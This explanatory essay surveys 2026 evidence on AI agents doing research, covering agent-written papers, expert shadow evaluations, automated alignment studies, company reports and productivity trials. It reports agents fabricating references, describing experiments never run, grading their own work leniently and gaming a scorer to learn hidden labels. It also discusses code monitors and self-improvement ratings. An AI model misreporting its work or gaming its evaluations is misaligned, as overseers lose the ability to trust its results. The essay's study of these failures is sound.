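An agent working on a scored task finds out after every attempt whether it improved, but most research has no such score. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people can reliably adjust a language model's personality. She has to decide what counts as a personality trait, which models to test and which other explanations to rule out. If the experiment fails, she has to work out whether the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small. Software can check that her numbers match the logs, but someone who knows the field has to judge whether the experiment answers the question and whether the answer matters.

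Expert judgement is slow and inconsistent. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, have twice had two committees review the same papers. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Relying on experts also removes the agent's main advantage, which is that it can try a hundred ideas and keep the best when scoring is automatic, because no expert will review a hundred drafts.

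### AI-written papers and their reviewers

In 2024 the company Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist, which generated research ideas, ran experiments, and wrote and reviewed papers in three areas of machine learning. The 2025 version replaced the fixed sequence of steps with a branching search. Its developers submitted three of its papers for blind review at a workshop at ICLR, another leading conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and they withdrew it as agreed in advance. Later that year the company Intology reported that ACL, a major conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main proceedings. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

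These were firsts, but an acceptance is weak evidence that a system reliably does good research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that AI-written papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If reviewers accepted one in five weak papers, a developer who submitted ten would have an 89% chance of at least one acceptance.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (May 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the code and logs behind papers written by AI agents. They gave three commercial agents brief guidelines and 13 computer science topics, from compilers to computer vision. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.6, Codex on GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code on K2.5. Each agent made three attempts at each topic, choosing its own idea, testing it and writing it up, which produced 117 papers.

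An AI reviewer from Stanford that reads only the manuscript gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. It gave a sample of human submissions to ICLR, weighted to match the conference's acceptance rate, a slightly lower average of 5.42. However, this reviewer is bad at telling good papers from bad ones. It gave accepted human papers an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, whereas human reviewers gave them 6.54 and 5.02. Zhang and colleagues judged that its reviews favoured acceptance for 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, so a favourable review raises the chance that a paper was accepted only to about 41%.

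AI reviewers that could also inspect the code and logs gave lower scores, averaging about 4.6 for Claude Code, 4.5 for Codex and 3.4 for Kimi Code. Zhang and colleagues then examined every paper themselves. The table shows how many of each agent's 39 papers had each problem.

| Problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or methods did not match the code and logs | 12 | 2 | 30 |
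| Invented or incorrect references | 14 | 3 | 28 |
| Experiments too small | 10 | 16 | 32 |
| Experiments differed from the plan | 7 | 8 | 13 |

Codex was the most trustworthy, partly because it attempted less. It often presented its work as a pilot study, so it had no need to exaggerate, but its papers offered little evidence for any conclusion. Better hardware didn't help, since Codex's average score fell slightly when the researchers reran its GPU topics on eight much faster chips. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

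Zhang and colleagues also compared their agents with FARS, an automated research system from the company Analemma that had produced more than a hundred papers at a reported cost of $104,000, or about $1,000 a paper, compared with $9 for theirs. The Stanford reviewer gave 102 FARS papers an average of 5.06, which is lower than Claude Code's average, and only one reached 6, which they treat as the acceptance threshold. They take this as a success for simple scaffolds, but the comparison depends on the same unreliable reviewer, and they did not check FARS's code and logs. It is therefore better evidence that papers have become cheap to produce than that either system does good research.

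### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues used better-informed judges, researchers who had already spent months on the same question as the agent. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work. The agent can't have seen the answer in training and can't look it up.

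They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about whether changes to a language model's weights could separate, measure and control its personality traits. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data. When the data changes, these models can become less accurate without anyone noticing. The task was to design an alarm that would go off when a change reduced accuracy, but not when the change was harmless. The alarm had to work without access to the correct answers.

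For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had $3,000 to spend on the model, rented GPUs and access to the internet. The deadline was five days, but Kirgis and colleagues added a sixth because the agents had handed in papers that their own AI reviewer had rejected.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results, except for five cases in which helper agents did so and the main agent caught it.

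Even so, the researchers rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 and the alarm paper 1 on a six-point scale. The main problem was that the agents gave up on good ideas too soon. The alarm agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, after small tests that relied mostly on artificial changes to the data. It then argued that looking inside the model gave no advantage in detecting a loss of accuracy. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

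AI reviewers had already given the agents many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to design better experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, the Stanford tool that Zhang and colleagues found so undiscriminating.

To test whether the scaffold had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. The agent used a real dataset that had changed over time, which was a clear improvement on the first attempt. But it spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly or write it up. Again it made no original contribution. This makes a faulty scaffold a less likely explanation, although the team had spent less time adapting Codex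 than the first scaffold. They had earlier tried to fix the problems by having Claude Fable 5 rewrite the first scaffold, but it made sweeping changes based on a single example, without much success.

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, twelve of the team's collaborators gave a median chance of 30% that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that were the true rate, two rejections in a row would happen about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). Ruling out a 30% success rate with 95% confidence would take nine straight rejections. The low grades and the logs are more informative. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs and found much the same weaknesses in every run.

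The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. That could have affected which papers they chose and what they noticed in the logs. On the other hand, almost all of the collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, and the published results contradict that expectation. OpenAI, which has the opposite interest, also lists research judgement and experiment planning among its agents' weaknesses, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*.

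### Tests in autumn 2026

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September 2026. Ten scientists, most connected with US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. The tasks were easier than choosing a question from scratch, and most were not AI research. Still, about half of the tasks required the agent to work out which experiment would settle the question.

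None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions. The integrity check alone ruled out 114, mostly because they described work that was never done, didn't match their own code, or reported numbers that the records contradicted. Astra did much better on this check than the older models, with 11 of its 15 papers passing. Six of GPT-5.6 Sol's papers passed, as did four of Opus 5.5's and none from the other six models.

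The score of zero exaggerates how bad the papers were, because missing a single condition was enough for a paper to fail. Astra met 98% of the integrity conditions and 84% of the conditions on the research itself. If a paper had 30 independent conditions of each kind, an agent with those rates would pass every integrity condition 55% of the time, but every research condition only 0.5% of the time. Some conditions were also clerical, and 128 papers lacked required files or records, such as a plan written before the experiments. A more serious problem is that 83 papers also missed the scientists' scientific targets.

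Astra also graded the papers, including its own, which received the highest grades. The scientists agreed with its judgments of scientific quality only about two thirds of the time, according to Inc. Russia.

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them. In one case, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments off its schedule, then wrote a checking program based on that schedule. The program reported that all 41 experiments were complete. In 34 attempts, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but carried on, much as the agents did in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment.

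In a larger trial, 35 laboratories had 936 agents do AI research on the platform alphaXiv over 12 weeks up to November 2026. People set broad themes and budgets, and the agents chose their own hypotheses, published 936 studies and criticised each other's work. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of human preprints.

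Two blind judges rated a sample of 202 agent papers well above comparable human work for experimental rigour (9.02 out of 10 against 7.00) and slightly below it for novelty (7.05 against 7.45). Both judges were AI systems, according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report. In the same trial, when reviewers followed up important criticisms by rerunning the code and checking the data, the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of 156 cases, according to Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*. This makes the high marks for rigour hard to trust, although the 156 cases had already attracted serious criticism, so the reversal rate for all 936 studies may be lower.

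### Research with a measurable goal

Agents have done far better on open problems that come with a score. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described a team of Claude agents at Anthropic working on how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model labels the training examples, with many mistakes, and the strong model should learn to do better than its teacher. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

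PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher scores 60 and the strong model would score 80 with correct labels. If the strong model scores 75, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

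That is an impressive result on a real research problem, but it helped the agents that they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They used this to cheat in ways the researchers had not predicted. For example, an agent could change one answer, see whether the score rose, and so learn the correct label. The agents' best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, but another method failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods in Anthropic's own training system, with Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it badly, but a method can also fit a small test too closely to be useful elsewhere.

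A follow-up study with stricter controls, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had agents running on Opus 4.8 train small models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattering users by agreeing with them. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip, and a separate program scored it on several benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read their code before each run and rejected methods that broke the rules.

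The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. They also worked on a benchmark the agents didn't know about, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of those attempts produced a method the researchers reported as best.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven problems from the set. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. But the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

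The headline figures also overstate the gap between the agents and the human researchers. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score and the researchers 20%. But the human figure is an average over six people's proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The costs were similar too. Five agents searching for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 in model use, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips. Eight hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

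In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is one of the few cases of an AI system doing part of the work of training a leading model largely by itself. The experiment covered only the ten behaviours being measured, and improving a model's behaviour doesn't make it better at research.

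### Why the same models succeed and fail

The choice of model can't explain the difference in results. Opus 4.6 wrote Claude Code's unsuccessful papers and also came close to a perfect score in the weak-to-strong study. Opus 4.8 failed on both NeurIPS questions but beat the proposals of 28 researchers.

Fast feedback explains a lot of it. An agent that gives up on a good idea too early does little harm if agents can try 150 more ideas and a program picks out the best. The alarm agent had no such program, so when it misread six small experiments, the whole project went wrong. Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty in their own field, where some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, so each test would require a long run.

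People had also done much of the difficult thinking in the successful studies. They chose the problem, decided how to measure success and looked for ways the agents could cheat. This mattered because when Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Wen and colleagues say the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations. The dependence claim therefore still holds for these studies, but people contributed mostly through the evaluator.

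It is less clear that agents need people to suggest what to try. In the weak-to-strong study, agents did much better when each started from a different broad direction. In the later study, starting from a specific human idea made no difference. The two results don't conflict, because the tasks and models differed, but neither suggests that an expert's detailed proposal helps much once an agent can easily test its own ideas.

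The standards also differed, because conference reviewers want something new, while a benchmark measures only how well a method works. On the problem of models that flatter users, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique. Reviewers might reject a paper on any of them, but that wouldn't matter to a company that wants a better model. Wen and colleagues question whether agents need research taste at all, or only enough variety in what they try. Their point is fair when an experiment takes half an hour on one chip, but much weaker for full-size training runs, where a company can try only a few ideas.

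A reliable AI reviewer would weaken the distinction between the two kinds of research, because agents could use its scores to improve a paper, just as they use scores to improve a program. Kirgis and colleagues think their results hint that such a reviewer is possible, since the agents' own reviewer never accepted their bad papers. But it had no good papers to judge, so it might have rejected those too.

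## What AI companies report about AI in their own research

AI companies can see how agents perform on real projects every day, which outside researchers rarely can. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google described how AI contributes to their own research. Each company chose its own measures and collected its own figures, so the figures aren't comparable, and outsiders can check very few of them.

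### Anthropic's code and its automation index

Anthropic said in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Merged code is code accepted into a shared codebase, so the figure excludes drafts that engineers threw away. The Next Web reported the same figure in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, but The Decoder's headline was *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

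Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, covers AI research and development more broadly and rates how large a part Claude plays in it. According to Anthropic, Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, though people still supervise work at this level, which Anthropic labels AL4. At a lower level, Claude collaborates with researchers. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, reports that Claude worked at that level or higher in over 90% of the measured tasks. Subtracting the 26% that Claude led leaves about two thirds in which it collaborated without leading.

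Anthropic understandably used its own models to make these ratings, since people could hardly read the records of so much work. However, AI judges in several published experiments have approved incorrect work. A constant bias towards generous ratings could make the 26% too high, but it would not easily explain the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. The rating models may also miss decisions that researchers made in conversation and never wrote down.

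### OpenAI's automated research intern

*Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company based this claim on its own measurements, and its definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system may receive.

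OpenAI used an AI classifier to assess how well agents did on tasks that researchers had given them. The company grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. It found that success rates generally rose between January and July. However, in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once. That figure counts one-line corrections and complete changes of plan alike. OpenAI adds that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so tasks lasting several days probably take even more human help.

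Ramez Naam looked at the same data in September and concluded that reliability on real research tasks had stayed flat from January to July. The tasks kept changing, so it is hard to tell from success rates alone whether the agents improved. If researchers gave agents harder work as the models got better, the success rate could stay flat. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, since one six-hour task can be much harder than another. Researchers were also getting better at writing instructions and choosing suitable tasks, which could raise the success rate even if the models stayed the same.

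Naam's reading matters because researchers were giving agents many more tasks. At the same failure rate, ten times as many tasks will produce ten times as many failures for somebody to find and fix.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 hours for every hour people worked, equivalent to about one agent running around the clock for each person working an eight-hour day. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total time people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of model time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

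eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours going round in circles still adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI also reports a record number of experiments per researcher, but its computing power had grown substantially since 2025, so agents may not deserve all the credit.

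The most convincing sign that agents replaced some human work is the falling use of OpenAI's internal help services. Several teams held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they took those questions instead. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that agents were answering questions that researchers would otherwise have taken to a colleague.

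OpenAI has commercial reasons to make its agents look useful, but it also drew attention to the risks. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about the dangers of faster progress at the same time as the news. He called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

### OpenAI's "High" rating for self-improvement

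In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI had released with that rating. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the decision from OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. A Russian-language news report, InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), also gives the rating. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach "High".

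OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defined two levels in its April 2025 version:

- **High:** the model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.
- **Critical:** the model can fully automate AI research. The evidence could be an agent that outperforms human research scientists. It could also be a new generation of models in one fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024, at a pace that lasts for several months.

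OpenAI gives the example of a generation taking four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. A fivefold acceleration would therefore be enough for a Critical rating, although refuting the speed claim would take a tenfold one. Under the policy, that rating would require OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI defines High capability by a model's effect on a whole research staff, but its tests measure how well the model does set tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these tests for an earlier model, released in September. One test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to fixing 32 of them, but this was below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. Three days later, the company announced its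 research intern. The announcement is compatible with the test result, because a system can handle well-defined tasks without being as useful as a mid-career engineer.

In the NanoGPT test, the score is the share of the original training time that the model saves:

score = (original time − new time) / original time

According to therandomarchivist, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 42.87% and GPT-6.2 Sol 14.59%. The September card lists the best human solution at 72.38%. At those scores, if the original program took 100 minutes, Sol's version would take about 85, Astra's 57 and the best human version 28. The best human program would still be about twice as fast as Astra's, assuming that OpenAI had not changed the test by November. OpenAI cautions that success on this small task doesn't show that a model can design and run full-size pretraining.

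thezvi calls the new NanoGPT score a "huge jump" and thinks the tests are good enough when OpenAI combines them with experience of using the model internally. That is reasonable, but it makes the rating largely a company's judgement of its own product. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that, in the system card for the earlier GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked danger that no outside evaluator had tested. It also criticises OpenAI for not defining a "generational improvement" or how many months count as "several".

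The post proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. Using an independent measurement would be an improvement, but two working months is roughly 350 hours, and METR already considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours. METR would need a much harder set of tasks before anyone could apply the rule.

### Google's statements

Google's executives have been less specific about the effect on their research. therandomarchivist quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on 14 October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Brin said Google's researchers and models were working together to create the next models. This describes assisted research, but doesn't establish whether each generation of models speeds up the next by more than the last one did.

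Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already helping Google to train and release models faster. He expected recursive self-improvement to accelerate this work further over the next 12 months. therandomarchivist's account of these statements includes no measurements. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time is more precise, but it measures the effect of one improvement rather than AI's overall effect on Google's research.

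### Why a share of code or tasks is not a speed-up

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its merged code and that AI made its research significantly faster. But the company did not yet believe that its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

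One reason is Amdahl's law. Speeding up coding doesn't speed up the rest of a researcher's work. If she spends 30% of her week writing code, and AI does 80% of that work without taking any of her time, she works only about 1.3 times as fast overall.

AI may also write code that nobody would otherwise have written. If a team keeps writing 100 lines a day by hand and its agents add 400 more, AI's share of the code is 80%. That share would be the same whether the extra code ran valuable experiments or produced charts that nobody looks at.

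Somebody then has to check the code that AI writes. A change that once took ten hours to write might now take one hour to request and four to review, so the work would go only twice as fast even though AI wrote every line. The Next Web and The Decoder both report that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

The same problem applies to Anthropic's index. If the 26% of work that Claude led took people no time, and the rest went at its old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because people still supervise that work, or larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work.

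Faster coding helps less when experiments have to wait for chips. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59.2% in a week. Extra work on other models quickly made up for about 85% of the drop. This suggests researchers had plenty of other experiments ready to run. If so, agents that write experiments faster will partly just lengthen the queue. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its usage figures, and says computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

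The share of code written by AI can also understate AI's contribution. An agent that finds a one-line mistake before a long training run may save weeks of computing but adds almost nothing to that share.

### What people still do

OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a list of research activities from Epoch AI, a research organisation. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they did more of every kind of work, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. Measuring output by text volume understates planning, since dropping a project takes one sentence and carrying it out may take thousands of lines of code. But OpenAI also says directly that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or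 release a system.

Anthropic likewise says that people are still better than AI at choosing which problems matter and recognising when an approach is a dead end. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment, for example, gave up on good ideas too soon.

By the companies' own accounts, the dependence claim still holds for choosing what to research and judging the results. These decisions may take only a small part of the working week, but they determine what thousands of agents work on. Code review, by contrast, grows with the amount of code, so it has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

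Companies therefore have a strong reason to automate more of the checking. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising training. The company's monitoring system for its Astra models still alerts people, who can stop the work. Automating more of this supervision would save time, but any mistakes that the AI supervisors missed could end up in the next model.

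## Surveys and trials of how much faster AI makes developers and researchers

Measuring how much time AI saves requires comparing work done with AI to similar work done without it. Knowing how much of a company's code AI writes isn't enough. Surveys ask people how much faster they think AI makes them, while trials let people use AI on a random half of their tasks and time all of them. The two methods have given very different answers, and most of the evidence comes from software developers in general, not from AI researchers.

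### Developers who felt faster but were slower

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on mature projects they had known for an average of five years. As Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains, each developer chose tasks from an existing to-do list, split large ones into pieces of an hour or two, and forecast how long each piece would take with and without AI.

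METR then randomly decided, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tools they liked, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took. The developers had made their forecasts before knowing whether they could use AI, so METR could use the forecasts to adjust for differences in difficulty between tasks.

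A task that would take the developers 100 minutes without AI would take them 119 minutes with it, according to the abstract of METR's paper, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints. On average, the developers had expected AI to cut the time to 76 minutes, and after the study they believed it had cut it to 80. Outside experts in economics had predicted 61 minutes, and those in machine learning 62.

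The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The gap between belief and measurement is much harder to dismiss, because even with a 2% slowdown the developers would have been wrong to believe they were a good deal faster. The trial is weak evidence of how fast people work with the tools of late 2026, which are far better. These developers also knew their own code extremely well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. But the trial is a good reason to doubt reports of speed-ups that weren't timed.

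### When developers would not work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report the results from more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
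| Second trial, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Taken at face value, the second trial's estimates mean that AI made the original developers about 1.2 times as fast and barely helped the new ones. But both intervals include no effect.

However, METR thinks the raw results probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

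Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the measured time savings. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the measured savings are zero.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some of the people who found working without AI most tedious. One developer who signed up finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

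METR concludes that AI was probably speeding up developers by early 2026, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes slightly further, saying the data suggest "material acceleration". That claim relies heavily on developers' expectations of how much time AI would save them, and the first trial showed how wrong such expectations can be. Still, a developer who expects a task to take 20 hours by hand and two with AI would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for AI to make no difference.

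The design has no obvious fix. METR could assign people, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI. Developers could then no longer hold back individual tasks, but it would be even harder to recruit people willing to give up AI completely. METR could instead give everyone the same fixed tasks, but those would be less like the developers' normal work. Trials also get more expensive as AI improves, because someone has to pay people to work more slowly without it.

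### Speed and value

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can cover work that is hard to time. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics, students, founders and managers. It asked how much AI increased the speed and value of their work.

METR illustrates the difference with an academic who uses AI to make a small website. Say the website takes her four hours of a 40-hour week and would have taken 120 hours by hand. She spends the other 36 hours on ordinary work at her usual speed. She has done 156 hours' worth of tasks in 40 hours, so she could truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But she would never have made the website without AI. If it is worth no more to her than four hours of ordinary work, AI has not increased the value of her week.

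The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about the value of respondents' work in three ways, including how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI and how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. The medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected the speed estimates to be higher than the value estimates, and was surprised that the gap wasn't bigger.

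Asked the same question about each date, survey respondents put their gain in value from AI at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's first trial was under way in March 2025. Developers in that trial thought AI had cut their time by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but METR measured them at about 0.84 times as fast. The survey's 1.3 is close to the developers' estimate and far from METR's measurement. The survey covered different people and work, so this doesn't prove it wrong, but its agreement with another set of self-reports is only weak evidence that it is right.

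The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, while METR's own staff and contacts were much more likely to respond. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they were more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, but they may instead have overcorrected for it.

METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could find public work by only two of them, and is confident that both had overstated their gains. In one other case, agents seemed to be doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value.

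Analysing records of people's work avoids some of the problems of relying on their memory. In January 2026, seven of METR's technical staff produced 5,305 transcripts while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and a METR researcher compared this with the time people had actually spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR (2026) describes this as a soft upper bound on the true gain. The figures cover only tasks on which people used the agent, and the method does not exclude tasks, like the website, that nobody would have done by hand.

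### Anthropic's staff polls

The largest claimed gains come from Anthropic's own researchers. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that in February 2026, their median estimate was a doubling of productivity with Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, the geometric mean, a type of average that limits the effect of a few very high answers, was a quadrupling.

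By October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported an average speedup of about 12 times, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The Indian Express takes these figures from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 12 times as the highest figure staff reported, not the average.

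*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, explains what even the earlier fourfold figure would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and losing them but having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Redwood considers a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely. Todd reports that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt put the true gain in labour productivity at around 1.6 times.

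According to Infobae, METR treated the October polls as very weak evidence because they were informal polls on the company's Slack that people answered with little effort, and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company, even if each answer was right. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, far less than a twelvefold increase.

The rise from 2 to 12 within a year might still reflect a real increase, since a habit of exaggerating would not by itself make the answers rise. But the published figures mix medians with two kinds of mean, and an employee who has just been given a better model might compare it with the previous model rather than with having no AI.

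### A survey that could hide a risk

A poorly designed survey can also make AI look less capable than staff think it is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffold. Because Anthropic wanted to rule out a dangerous capability, the risk was that the answers would understate what the model could do.

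METR criticised the survey in May 2026 in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The most serious objection to the question itself is that the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 49% and one who put it at zero would have ticked the same box. Even if all 16 had ticked it, the survey would not have shown that the risk was low.

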